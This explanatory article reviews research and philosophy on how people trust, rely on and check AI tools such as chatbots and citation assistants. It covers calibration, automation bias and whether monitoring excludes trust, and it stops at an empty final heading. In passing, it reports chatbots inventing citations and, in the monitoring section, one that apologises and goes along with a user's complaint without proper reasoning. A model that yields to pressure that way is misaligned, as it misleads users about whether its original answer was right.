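# Trust built through checking: how people come to trust AI systems, and how that trust is measured

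## What do trust, reliance and verification mean in work with AI?

Psychologists, computer scientists and human factors engineers (who study how people work with machines) research when people trust an AI system, whether the system deserves that trust, and what people then do with its output. This research has grown since chatbots such as ChatGPT came into daily use. These run on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to produce more of it. Chatbots write essays, computer code and summaries of research that are often right and sometimes wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one. People who use them therefore have to keep deciding whether to accept an answer, check it or discard it. On one view, people gain and lose trust in a system through these checks as they use it.

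Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy percent thought generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 11% called its results very trustworthy. About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check the output at least some of the time. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of how users handle a chatbot's false statements, found that 38% of participants said they always verify what they receive, 51% said they verify it selectively and 11% said they never do. People in both studies were describing their own behavior, and they probably overstated how much they check. Even so, many people evidently use systems they only partly believe,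 and the everyday word "trust" is too imprecise to describe them.

### Four things that come apart

Researchers developed this vocabulary before chatbots, for people who supervise automatic equipment, such as pilots, ships' officers and process plant operators. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, begins with cases of too much reliance and too little. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

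Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Both conditions matter. Someone who already knows the answer, or has nothing to lose by a wrong one, has no need of trust. (Some philosophers object that one can rely on a machine but cannot, strictly, trust it, because it has no good will towards anyone; the psychological sense of the word is thinner than theirs.)

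Other writers have defined trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or as the act of doing so. Lee and See prefer "attitude" because they think beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention may or may not lead to behaviour. Reliance is the behaviour of using or following a system's output, and it also depends on factors such as workload, self-confidence and lack of time. An operator may trust a controller completely but not have the minute it takes to switch it on. If trust were the behaviour itself, that operator would count as distrustful, and a hurried person who follows a machine because they have no alternative would count as trusting it.

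Trustworthiness is how well a system actually does what people trust it to do in a given task and setting. Verification, or checking, means seeking evidence of whether an output is correct without relying on the system's own statements.

A researcher asks an AI tool for five papers that support a claim in an article. Such tools have given her invented references before, so her trust in the list is low. She relies on the tool anyway, because its list is better than starting from nothing. She then verifies the list by opening each paper, and finds that four support the claim and the fifth is a real paper about something else. Checking doesn't change how trustworthy the tool is for this sort of request, but it gives her five observations of its trustworthiness. A colleague who trusts the tool highly might paste in all five references from the same list unread. He would be relying on it for more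 than she does, because she uses it only to find candidate papers and he also lets it settle whether they support the claim.

In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026) had 15 researchers think aloud as they used AI tools to explore the literature. One liked to read a paper's abstract first, to make sure that the tool had not made something up or taken it out of context, "because it did happen". Another recalled telling ChatGPT that a citation did not exist, after which it apologized and gave more references. The same participant had also found citations that were real but unrelated to the subject, so confirming that a paper exists is not enough to verify a citation.

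People's attitudes to AI and their behaviour also differ in larger samples. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which people report trusting an AI system but then do not use it. It also describes a cross-cultural study in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet changed their judgements about equally after advice from either.

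### Matching trust to the system

In Lee and See's account, trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. On a graph of trust against capability, calibrated trust is the diagonal, overtrust is the area above it, and distrust is the area below. The corresponding mistakes in behaviour are overreliance, following output one should have rejected, and underreliance, rejecting output one should have followed. Parasuraman and Riley called these misuse and disuse in their 1997 work on automation. The colleague who pastes in the fifth reference overrelies on the tool. If the doubting researcher had thrown the whole list away, she would have underrelied on it by rejecting four references she should have kept.

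A person's trust in a system can be right on average but wrong for particular tasks. The citation tool may do well on famous papers in a large field and badly on a small specialism, so someone who trusts it moderately for everything will trust it too little on the first and too much on the second. Lee and See therefore add two requirements. Resolution is how precisely differences in trust reflect differences in capability. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function, or to the system's performance at a particular moment, rather than to the system as a whole.

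Calibration has limits even as an ideal. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report from the American scientific advisory body, draws on work by Chiou and Lee to argue that calibrating trust does not help when a person and a machine tend to succeed and fail on the same cases, because neither can correct the other's mistakes, and that it can be sensible to rely on a system that does a job worse than a person would if this frees the person for something more important.

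### Where trust comes from

Some trust has nothing to do with checking. Hoff and Bashir's widely used 2015 model divides trust in automation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. *Trust in automated vehicles* links it to age, gender, culture and personality, which are all present before the person uses the system. Situational trust depends on the circumstances at the time. For a self-driving car, these include the weather, the light, a manoeuvre such as overtaking, and the user's self-confidence. Learned trust comes from what the user knows about the particular system.

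Learned trust is the only kind that can come from checking, and not all of it does. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* follows Hoff and Bashir in dividing learned trust into initial learned trust, which a person has before using the system, and dynamic learned trust, which forms during use. Much initial learned trust comes from reputation, which *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* lists with first-hand interaction as a source of learned trust. Reputation may or may not rest on other people's checks.

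Dynamic learned trust can also grow without any checking. Ten fluent answers feel like ten good experiences even if nobody verified them. Lee and See describe a similar effect in automation, where operators may monitor a highly trusted system less often, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults.

The other layers are also substantial. Everett and colleagues cite a systematic review in which average trust in AI, on a scale from 0 to 100, ranged from about 47 in Spain to about 80 in Malaysia. Part of that gap may reflect how people in different countries use rating scales. The number of answers they had checked probably explains little of it.

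### When checking lapses

Automation bias is the habit of relying on an automated recommendation instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) add in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* that people with this bias may ignore contrary information even when it is correct. The bias typically leads to a commission error, which is acting on a wrong recommendation. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the system did not flag it. The colleague makes a commission error when he cites the irrelevant paper. He would make an omission error if the tool had left out a well-known study that contradicts his claim and he never thought to look for one.

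Complacency is a failure of attention in which people monitor or check a system less than its reliability and the stakes call for. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, finds that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. This fits the experiments that Lee and See collect, in which people whose only job was to watch the automation caught almost all its failures, while people who also had other tasks missed many more. A repeat with highly experienced pilots gave the same result.

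The words "call for" matter in that definition, because looking less often at a very reliable machine may be a sound use of time. A missed error therefore does not by itself prove complacency. Lee and See mention a proposal that operators who miss some failures are striking a roughly optimal balance between the effort of monitoring and the chance that something goes wrong.

### Kinds of checking

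Checks differ mainly in what people consult. Many people use an outside source. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) lists lecture notes, textbooks, posted solutions and web searches among the sources students check. Opening a cited paper is the same kind of check. Such a check is as good as the source, provided the person reads it.

Others check answers against what they already know. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), students tested code by running it, but judged conceptual answers by whether they "sounded right". This takes almost no effort, but it fails where the user knows least. One interviewee in *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) accepted an inaccurate answer on an unfamiliar point of tax law, and later concluded that judging AI output depends on understanding the field.

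People can check AI-generated code by running it. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 written accounts from researchers who program, each describing one task done with an AI tool. In 52.8% of the accounts, the researcher ran the code. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, which are standard in professional software work. A successful run shows that the code executes, but not that its result is correct, and scientists often write code precisely because they do not know what the result should be.

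A formal proof checker, such as Lean, is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. An accepted proof covers every case in the statement, not just the cases somebody thought to test. A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the claim they had in mind.

People can also check an AI's answer by asking another person or another model. Only 2% of the accounts that O'Brien and colleagues collected mention review by someone else. Asking a second AI system is easier, and *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025), which develops a questionnaire on critical thinking in AI use, counts AI tools among the means of cross-checking. Disagreement between models is a useful warning, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because models that learned from much the same text can make the same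 mistake.

Finally, people check an AI's answer by asking the AI itself. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) separates cross-checking, which uses other sources, from double-checking, in which the user repeats the question to the same model, asks it for more detail or asks how confident it is. Of the student comments that mentioned verification, 30% described double-checking.

Asking the model to justify its answer is the weakest kind of check, because the model that made the error also writes the justification. A model can generate a fluent explanation for a false answer as readily as for a true one, and O'Brien and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations raised people's reliance whether or not the AI was right. They also note that models signal their own uncertainty poorly, which is a reason against asking for a confidence level.

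An explanation can still be useful if it gives the user something to check independently of the model. A student can ask for a source and open it, or use their own knowledge to check the reasoning line by line. If the answer changes each time the student repeats the question, the model is probably guessing, but a consistent answer may still be wrong.

### From cockpits to chatbots

Most of this vocabulary developed around machines with few possible outputs, such as an alarm that sounds or stays silent, or a pump controller that is on or off. Li and colleagues contrast such automation, which performs repetitive tasks by static rules, with AI that has to cope with uncertainty and new situations. Lee and See already acknowledged in 2004 that reliance comes in degrees, but they treated it as switching a machine on or off to keep the discussion manageable.

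That simplification does not hold for a language model. An answer may run to a page and contain thirty separate claims, some true, some false, some a matter of taste. The user keeps a few, rewrites others and asks again, and the next answer depends on the objections to the last one. The researcher with the five papers keeps four, drops one and asks for a replacement, so there is no one recommendation that she accepts or rejects. A false reference that ends up in print is still clearly a "commission error", but it is hard to say what following the AI would mean for the exchange as a whole. Checking also happens during the exchange. When she tells the tool that the fifth paper is off topic, she is both reporting the result of a check and giving the next instruction.

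## What does it mean to say that trust is constructed through verification?

Opening the five papers led the researcher to trust her citation tool for some purposes but not others. People who study AI use often say that trust in cases like this is constructed, negotiated or earned through verification. That can mean at least three things, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### Fifteen researchers thinking aloud

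Gautam and Choi argue most directly that trust is constructed through verification. Each of their 15 participants spent 60 to 90 minutes on a recorded video call, thinking aloud while exploring literature close to their own field. This method records judgements as people form them, whereas an interview afterwards would produce a tidier account. Participants began with whatever AI tool they preferred. They then used Research Rabbit, which finds papers by following citations and similarities between texts, to identify a few lines of research from one starting paper. Next, they followed up one of those lines with Elicit, which uses a language model to extract and summarise the contents of papers, and judged its summaries. Finally, they discussed how they usually work.

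Eleven of the 15 had no settled, general trust in AI tools. They had to construct trust and keep re-establishing it through verification. Gautam and Choi argue that this is because the tools often look reliable when they are not, so even an answer that seems well grounded needs a separate check.

Eight participants re-checked names, years and citations by hand, often the same detail more than once. A doctoral student in climate science compared the tool's claims with established facts and asked it for its reasoning, "trying to build the trust here by seeing how the system is actually working". Gautam and Choi call this logical auditing, and their evidence for it comes mainly from this student. Another doctoral student judged plots by their error bars and number of data points, using plots from her own earlier projects as the standard. Ten participants used AI only for low-stakes tasks, such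 as getting a first overview of a field, and did the core scientific work themselves.

Only some of these practices are independent checks, and asking the tool for its own reasoning is not one of them. Comparing a plot with past projects draws on outside knowledge, but it shows whether the plot looks like competent work, which is not quite the same as whether it is right. Keeping AI to low-stakes tasks limits the harm from an unnoticed error but doesn't help anyone find it. All 15 participants also relied on social cues, such as whether they knew an author's earlier work, how often others had cited a paper and where it had appeared. Readers can use those cues to help judge the scientists, but not to judge whether the AI has described their paper correctly.

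Gautam and Choi also interpret the same behaviour in two ways. When they discuss transparency, they treat repeated manual checking as a sign that researchers lack trust in AI output, but when they discuss trust, they treat checking as how researchers build it. Both could be true of one person, who checks because she is suspicious and becomes less so when the output passes. But most of the episodes they quote describe a loss of trust. Their examples include invented references, real citations with no connection to the topic, and a teaching associate who abandoned AI tools after too many confident and poorly grounded answers. On this evidence, people find it easier to describe how a check reduced their trust in a tool than how one increased it.

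The sample is small and unusual. Ten or eleven participants were doctoral students (the text and the participant table disagree), and most of those were far enough along to have learned research before AI tools were common. Participants worked on topics close to their own subjects, so they knew enough to check. They used two specified tools for one session, and one of the tasks was to evaluate AI summaries, so the assignment itself required some of the checking. Gautam and Choi acknowledge that thinking aloud may also change how people think. They write in their discussion that participants verified each AI output, which is more than their counts show.

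### Students and social media analysts

*From Retrieval to Synthesis* uses similar language but draws on a different kind of evidence. It analyses 10,536 messages from the ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates at one American university between December 2022 and January 2024, and concludes that trust is negotiated "turn by turn" and is not a fixed disposition. Chat histories have an advantage over interviews because they record what people did when no researcher was asking. One student spent fourteen turns testing claims about set theory one at a time and corrected the model's notation. Another, in a 62-turn geology session, periodically asked whether the model was sure before accepting its answer.

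This pattern was the rarest of the five that the study identifies, appearing in only 7 of the 36 histories. The words "are you sure" occur six times in the whole collection. Students who caught a mistake usually corrected it and seldom began to doubt the system. So only a minority negotiated trust turn by turn, and only some of the time, while accepting a fluent answer without checking it was more common. The histories probably understate checking somewhat, because a student who looked something up in a textbook left no trace of it in the chat.

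The study also counts some silences as judgements about trust. ChatGPT gave a student looking for recent young-adult fiction the title of a novel that does not exist, with a detailed synopsis and a publication date. When the student asked where to find it, ChatGPT could suggest only bookstores and libraries. The student asked one unrelated question and let the session lapse. The student may have lost trust in ChatGPT, but may equally have found another book or left for an unrelated reason.

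Wang, Karwankar and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis*, tested AI4OSN, a platform that helps researchers collect and sort posts from the social network X. Eighteen people each used it for about 45 minutes. They labelled at least 25 posts as relevant or irrelevant to a topic they had chosen, wrote instructions for an AI labeller, and compared its labels with their own. In interviews afterwards, they connected their trust to accuracy, consistent results over time, explanations, familiarity, and confirmation by experts or people they trusted. Wang and colleagues conclude that people develop trust from such things rather than assuming it by default.

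Participants mostly kept their own labels when the labeller disagreed with them, changing about 16% of those labels. Their final labels still differed from its suggestions on about 52% of posts, and one participant said that she would rely entirely on her own judgement. Yet the group mostly agreed that the AI-written summary reflected the data, rating that statement 3.9 out of 5. Trusting the summary more than the labeller may have been sensible, since the platform built the summary from the participants' own labels wherever it had them.

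But 45 minutes is too short to watch trust develop, so the remarks about growth over time are recollections or predictions. There was also no answer key, so participants had little basis for judging accuracy except whether the AI agreed with them. *DeTAILS* (2025), which tests an AI tool for sorting qualitative data into themes, has the same problem. Its participants said that the tool had to earn their trust, and one way it did so was by matching what they already thought, which is weak evidence of accuracy.

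### Three claims in one phrase

On the causal reading, a check raises people's trust in a system when its answer passes and lowers it when the answer fails. This is a psychological claim, and testing it requires measuring trust before and after people learn whether the system was right.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) came close to that test in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. Their 240 participants worked with a simulated AI that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images, and they reported how accurate they thought it was as the results came in. Their beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, would predict. For example, suppose someone thinks an AI is right 80% of the time, as firmly as if she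 had seen it get eight out of ten answers right. After one wrong answer, her estimate should fall to eight out of eleven, or about 73%. If she updated at the participants' rate, it would fall only to about 76%. Participants were also more likely to hand a decision to the AI when they thought it was more accurate.

In this experiment, though, the results simply arrived. In ordinary work people have to go and get them, and whether they bother depends on more than trust: a quarter of the participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* said they decide by what a mistake would cost. The interviews support the causal reading in a modest form, because people describe particular checks that changed their minds. They cannot show how large the change was or how long it lasted. (The survey in *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) found no association between trust and checking,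 but this is weak evidence against the causal reading, since checks that pass and checks that fail push trust in opposite directions.)

On the epistemic reading, only checks, or something that can stand in for them, give a person good reason to trust. How people come to trust a system doesn't settle whether their trust is justified, since they may trust it for bad reasons. Requiring each person to do the checking seems too strict. Hardly anyone tests a thermometer against a laboratory standard, but people are still justified in believing what it shows because somebody else tested the design. The AI4OSN participants who wanted an expert to verify the output seem to have had something like this looser version in mind, where others can do the checking.

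If trust that grew out of checks matched a system's accuracy better than trust that grew out of its tone or reputation, that would be indirect evidence for the epistemic reading, in which checks justify trust. Testing this would require knowing how often the AI was right, which neither the interviews nor the chat histories record. Gautam and Choi favour the epistemic reading, but they build it into their definition of trust in AI-supported research as a *justified* willingness to rely on the system. Under that definition, someone who relies on the system for no good reason does not trust it. Lee and See's definition requires only an attitude, so under it that person's trust is real but unjustified.

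The most ambitious reading is the constitutive one, on which trust in this sort of work is a maintained practice of checking, not a separate result of it. Similarly, being on speaking terms with someone consists partly in speaking to them. The idea draws on research on technology in its social setting. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) reviews accounts of this type, on which people negotiate trust in particular settings and place it in a whole arrangement of institutions, professionals and ways of holding someone to account, of which the AI system is one part.

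Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude can't refute the constitutive reading, which uses the word for a practice. But on the constitutive reading, trust ends when the checking stops, even if nothing has gone wrong, whereas on the causal reading it can outlast the checks that produced it. People who skip the checks are therefore an awkward case for the constitutive reading. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), after a short trial of an AI system for literature reviews, 22 of 63 participants said they would accept its summaries and reports without additional checking. A defender of that reading could reply that these people rely on the system without trusting it. This is consistent, but most of the 22 would probably find that description surprising.

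The interviews don't favour the constitutive reading over a simpler one, in which trust is an attitude that fades or comes under suspicion and has to be renewed. Someone with that attitude would check just as often and describe it in the same way. Gautam and Choi's findings are also in tension with each other. They report that most participants had to re-establish trust continually, but they describe the student who audited the tool's logic as earning trust in increments. If trust accumulates, checks should eventually become less necessary, whereas past checks count for little if people must remake it each time.

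### Where else trust might come from

Besides verification, trust can come from a person's general readiness to trust automation, which is the dispositional layer of Hoff and Bashir's model. Biswas and colleagues found that, before participants had seen any results, each extra point on a five-point scale of this readiness went with an estimate of the AI's accuracy about 8 points higher, out of 100. The difference was still about 7 points after adjusting for AI literacy and how much people enjoy thinking. People at opposite ends of the scale would therefore start roughly 30 points apart, and since people revise their beliefs slowly, some of that gap should remain after a fair number of checks. Everett and colleagues report that extraverted, open and agreeable people tend to trust AI systems more readily.

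The student study contrasts negotiated trust with a fixed disposition, but that contrast needs some measure of disposition, and the researchers collected nothing about the students beyond their chats. Seven of the 36 students were sceptics, which is roughly what one would expect if some people were simply sceptical by temperament. But disposition can't easily explain why one researcher trusts the same tool for an overview of a field and not for a citation. It seems best suited to explaining how much people trust a tool at first.

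A second possibility is that trust depends largely on tone and design. Everett and colleagues argue that people infer trustworthiness from slight cues, as they do with one another, so engineers can build a reliable system but cannot program people's trust in it. *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025) describes an AI tool with three verification features: sources, a double check, and a way to compare answers. Participants trusted the tool more because of these features, and one said that AI tools without them seem not to care whether their information is true. Another said her trust increased because she could still compare answers when no double-check result was available. Part of the increase in trust evidently came from having the option to check and from the impression that the tool was conscientious. A poor system with a prominent "verify" button might well gain trust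 in the same way.

If impressions come before checking, they can also determine whether people check at all. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* uses the name "Affective Trust Trap" for the risk that a warm and confident chatbot makes people less vigilant. Seven of Gautam and Choi's participants had noticed a related cognitive risk, an assertive tone that stayed the same whether or not a clear answer existed. But they were experienced researchers, and an associate professor among them worried that students would not be able to tell when the information applied. The idea that impressions come first may fit newcomers better than it fits these researchers.

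McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, treat trust as something a team can manage. They adapt a model from research on human teams, in which inputs lead to outputs through mediators, and the outputs become inputs to the next round. The inputs are characteristics of the people, the AI and the setting. The mediators are trust itself and team processes such as planning, coordinating and checking a teammate's work for errors. The outputs may be a willingness to collaborate at first and good performance later. In one of their examples, an AI that monitors a system finds a reading it can't identify and alerts a person, who acts on the alert or gives the AI feedback. This ends one "performance episode", and any change in the person's trust carries over into the next.

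In CHAI-T, checking is one process among several. McGrath and colleagues suggest that close monitoring may help build appropriate trust early on and become less necessary over time. Their goal is calibrated trust, and they assign much of the responsibility for reaching it to the people who design the system, the workflow and the training. The researchers Gautam and Choi studied had no such support, and each had to improvise. However, CHAI-T is a proposal and includes no experiment of its own, and McGrath and colleagues caution that processes from human teams may not carry over to teams that include AI.

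The frameworks disagree about whether checking should fade, and the answer may depend on the work. An AI that monitors the same instrument every day builds a track record that a person can reasonably rely on, while a chatbot that supplies references on a new subject each week gives its user much less to go on. Finding out would mean following the same people for months and recording their trust, their checks and the system's errors. If people checked less while errors stayed rare and trust held steady, that would favour CHAI-T. If trust fell once people stopped checking, even though nothing had gone wrong, that would be some evidence for the constitutive reading. Gautam and Choi, and Wang and colleagues, call for longer studies of this general kind.

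## Is a person who checks the AI still trusting it?

If trust in an AI tool grows out of checking, then a researcher who opens all five papers the tool listed for her is on her way to trusting it. Many philosophers would say instead that checking up on someone means withholding trust from them, so a researcher who feels she has to open every paper doesn't trust the tool. Some experimenters make the same assumption when they score checking as a sign of distrust.

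### Why checking seems to exclude trust

The philosopher Annette Baier, whose 1986 essay shaped the modern debate, called trust "a fragile plant" that "may not endure inspection of its roots", even if the roots were healthy before anyone looked. She was writing about inspecting what a relationship of trust rests on, but later writers have also applied her remark to checking what the trusted person does. Baier did not think that all trust deserves protection from inspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes a moral test she proposed, which a relationship fails if it would become unstable once one side knew what the other was relying on to keep it going, such as a threat or a hidden fault. A user who found that her trust in a chatbot rested on its confident tone would have good reason to give up that trust.

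The usual example of watching someone's behaviour comes from Wanderer and Townsend. Parents hire a babysitter and follow the evening on a remote video feed. Most people would say that these parents don't trust the babysitter, and that this is why they use the camera. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has a similar case, in which someone trusts another person to drive straight home after work and then secretly follows them the whole way.

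The political theorist Russell Hardin offers a reason for these reactions. He argues that trusting people involves accepting the risk that they will abuse the freedom one gives them. Monitoring removes that risk, and the trust with it. The argument also fits Lee and See's definition, which requires vulnerability. If the researcher's checks were certain to catch every error, she would have nothing left to trust the tool for. But real checks leave her exposed. For example, she may misread a paper, and opening the five papers on the list won't reveal a better one that the tool left out. By Hardin's argument, then, checking reduces the room for trust, but only a perfect check would remove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry similarly suggests only that, past some threshold, more monitoring means less trust.

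Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, instead defines trust by the truster's state of mind. To trust something, on this account, is to rely on it while putting its reliability out of mind. The truster is disposed both to accept at once that the thing will do its job and to turn away questions about whether it will. A novice climber puts weight on the rope gingerly and keeps telling herself to trust it, while an experienced climber gives the rope no thought and is free to think about the climb. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground without trusting it, because she examines it before each step. The researcher opening her papers one by one is in much the same position.

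On this account, trust is separate from a person's opinion about how reliable something is. Nguyen once had a head-on collision with a driver who had swerved across the road. Afterwards he thought no worse of the average driver and relied on other drivers as much as before, but he had lost his trust in them because he could no longer put them out of his mind. A scientist who studies the failings of human memory still trusts her own if she acts on her memory of today's appointments without questioning it. Someone who thinks chatbots often make mistakes, but uses their answers without checking them, also trusts them. Lee and See would more likely say that this person has little trust in the chatbot but relies on it anyway.

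### When watching does no harm

Philosophers who say that monitoring "undermines" trust may mean either of two claims, which a 2022 article distinguishes. The strong tension thesis is that a person who monitors someone on a task is, by doing so, not trusting them with that task at that time. The moderate tension thesis is only that monitoring wears trust away or stops it from forming.

The strong thesis applies to one task at a time, so it covers less than it seems to. The researcher can trust her tool to find candidate papers while checking what it says about them. According to the thesis, she would contradict herself only if she claimed to trust the tool's account of a paper while opening that paper to test the account.

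The article first argues against the moderate thesis with a case of unintended observation. Suppose someone trusts a reliable relative to do a long job, then happens to be somewhere they cannot avoid seeing the work. Their trust probably suffers if they watch with suspicion, but without suspicion, seeing the work makes no difference. So observation alone does not erode trust, and the moderate thesis must be narrowed to the claim that monitoring erodes trust when it expresses an intention to reduce risk.

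The article then argues that even the narrower claim is false, using the example of a couple after an affair. Alice has trusted Sam for ten years when he accidentally sends her a message meant for his lover. Sam ends the affair and promises that it is over, but he has damaged Alice's trust in his word, so she needs evidence that she can see for herself. The article cites therapists who support monitoring at this stage, such as free access to the partner's phone and computer, video calls from wherever he is, and saved receipts and hotel bills. In one case the unfaithful partner invited the other to sit beside him with a book while he used the computer. Such monitoring is meant to reduce the risk of another betrayal, yet the therapists treat it as part of how trust comes back.

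Therapists also advise couples to agree on a time limit for monitoring after an affair, and to relax the monitoring in steps as the unfaithful partner proves honest and consistent. One therapist calls this "lengthening the string". Without such a plan, the betrayed partner may become obsessed with the details of the affair, and the couple may settle permanently into the roles of guard and suspect.

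Surveillance would presumably still damage a couple with no history of an affair, as the article accepts, but one kind of exception is enough to refute a claim about all monitoring. The article also says that monitoring is plausibly indispensable after an affair, though not sufficient by itself. Its evidence for this is weaker, because therapists' cases and advice can show that some couples recover their trust with the help of monitoring, but not that the same couples would have failed without it.

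The argument also applies when the person being checked has done nothing wrong. In another of the article's cases, Margot has begun seeing Aiguo, but her last partner disappeared with a large sum of her money. A period of checking may let her trust Aiguo when otherwise she could not. In a third case, an experienced colleague supervises a well-qualified CIA recruit at first, because lives depend on the job, and the recruit works alone once she has proved competent. The recruit is the closest parallel to a new AI tool, because she arrives with good credentials and no history of letting this employer down.

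None of these cases refutes the strong thesis outright, because they can be read in two ways. On one reading, the affair destroys Alice's trust completely, and she trusts Sam again only after she stops monitoring him. Monitoring and trust never overlap, so the strong thesis survives. On the other reading, the affair leaves her with some trust, which is partly why she monitors Sam instead of leaving him, and her trust grows as she checks less often. She then trusts Sam to some degree to come straight home while also checking that he does. According to the article, the second reading is at least as plausible, and Alice may differ from the babysitter's parents because she also monitors in order to restore trust. A defender of the strong thesis can reply that any trust Alice has left must concern the evenings she does not check, and the example does not settle this disagreement.

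### Checking something that does not know it is watched

When people monitor each other, much of the harm comes from the effect on the person being watched. A babysitter who discovers a camera may take offence. Parents who lend a teenager the car partly to encourage responsibility, which philosophers call therapeutic trust, defeat their purpose if they follow behind. Neither problem arises when the researcher checks the AI's answer by opening a paper in another window. The tool cannot notice the check or be hurt by it, and her relying on it would not have made it more accurate, so the moderate thesis is much weaker here.

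However, some of the harm from watching falls on the person who watches, and that harm could carry over to AI. Someone who keeps looking for an AI's errors leaves open whether it is reliable, and may come to check out of habit or anxiety, as some betrayed partners do. Questioning a chatbot directly can also change its answers, though not because its feelings are hurt. One participant in the survey reported in *Verification Without Distrust* found it "a bit suspicious" that the chatbot apologised after a complaint and then went along with the user without proper reasoning. A user who gets this response learns that the chatbot gives way under pressure, but not whether its original answer was right.

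The case of unavoidable observation also applies to AI. A scientist who runs AI-written code because she needs its output will notice a crash whether or not she doubted the code, so this is not the kind of monitoring that the thesis rules out. But the researcher opens her five papers to protect herself from a false reference, so a different argument would be needed to show that her checking is compatible with trust.

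The rebuilding case supplies part of that argument. Once a citation tool has invented a reference, its confirmation that the next one is real is about as reliable as Sam's promise, and in both cases the remedy is evidence that does not depend on anyone's word. But Sam can also change his behaviour because Alice is hurt, and his willingness to open his phone is a sign that he wants to be accountable. Checking a citation tool gives no such sign, since the tool could not refuse.

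The reasons for relaxing the monitoring also differ. Therapists reduce it partly out of respect for the watched partner's autonomy, and partly because two people cannot live well as guard and suspect. Nobody owes a chatbot that respect, and the user's reasons to check less are that checking takes time and that the tool has done well so far on this kind of task. It therefore makes little sense for her to set an end date in advance, as a couple sensibly would. Alice can also assume that the Sam she checked last month is the Sam she lives with now, whereas a company may have replaced the model behind a chatbot since the user last checked it.

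Another distinction is between reducing the chance of a betrayal and limiting the damage if one occurs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it to explain why some precautions do not offend against trust. Parents who buy extra insurance before lending a teenager the car still trust the teenager, whereas parents who follow in another car probably do not. Checking an AI's output could be either kind of precaution, depending on what the person is trusting the AI to do. If the researcher is trusting it to produce real references, opening the papers is like buying insurance, because it does not change whether the references are real and only keeps false ones out of print. If she is trusting it to decide what goes into her article, opening the papers takes that decision back, and she is no longer trusting the AI with it.

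### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers would reject the question. Baier held that the owner of a broken alarm clock may be disappointed but not betrayed, and that without the possibility of betrayal there is only reliance. Karen Jones wrote in 1996 that one can trust only things that have wills, and that her old car was "reliable rather than trustworthy". If she is right, neither the researcher who opens the papers nor the colleague who pastes in the references unread trusts the AI tool.

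Jones's restriction may not exclude every AI system. She interpreted "having a will" broadly enough to include firms and government bodies, and said that the agents one can trust may be "natural or artificial". Her restriction clearly excludes cars, but whether it excludes a chatbot that can pursue a task over many steps depends on what counts as a will, which she did not settle in her 1996 remark.

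In *Trust in Technological Systems*, Nickel (2011) answers Jones by pointing to how people react when machines fail. A driver whose car won't start is often angry at the car. If the driver had only predicted that it would probably start, the failure should make the driver curious or lead to a revised estimate, since an unlikely event doesn't contradict a statement about likelihood. Nickel concludes that people feel entitled to a machine's performance, in that it is *supposed* to work. He adds that someone who bets on heads has no grounds for anger at a coin that lands tails, but may fairly be annoyed at one that fails to register in a vending machine.

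Nickel also argues that this is not just trust in the manufacturer, because the driver relies on the ignition firing, and the company's employees do not make it fire on a given morning. He claims only that the attitude exists and makes sense to the person who has it, not that it is ultimately justified. A sceptic could still say that anger at a car is a habit carried over from dealing with people.

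Nguyen gives a reason why a sense of betrayal might be fitting even when nothing was promised. People who have lived through earthquakes write of feeling betrayed by the ground, and people with failing memories feel betrayed by them. In both cases, the person had built the thing into their own way of acting and thinking. Nguyen would be annoyed if a bookshelf collapsed, but he reacts much more sharply if the steering in his car fails, because he uses the car almost as an extension of himself. He does not want to replace accounts like Jones's, which he thinks describe another form of trust. He also agrees with Nickel that the maker's intentions often don't matter. A climber deciding whether to use an old rope needs to know what has happened to that rope, even if its manufacturer meant well.

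Nguyen's wider use of "trust" has a practical advantage for AI tools. The researcher and her colleague both rely on the tool, and Jones would use the same word for what they do. But he has stopped asking whether the references are right and she hasn't, and that difference is what matters for whether errors get through.

### Checking first, then not checking

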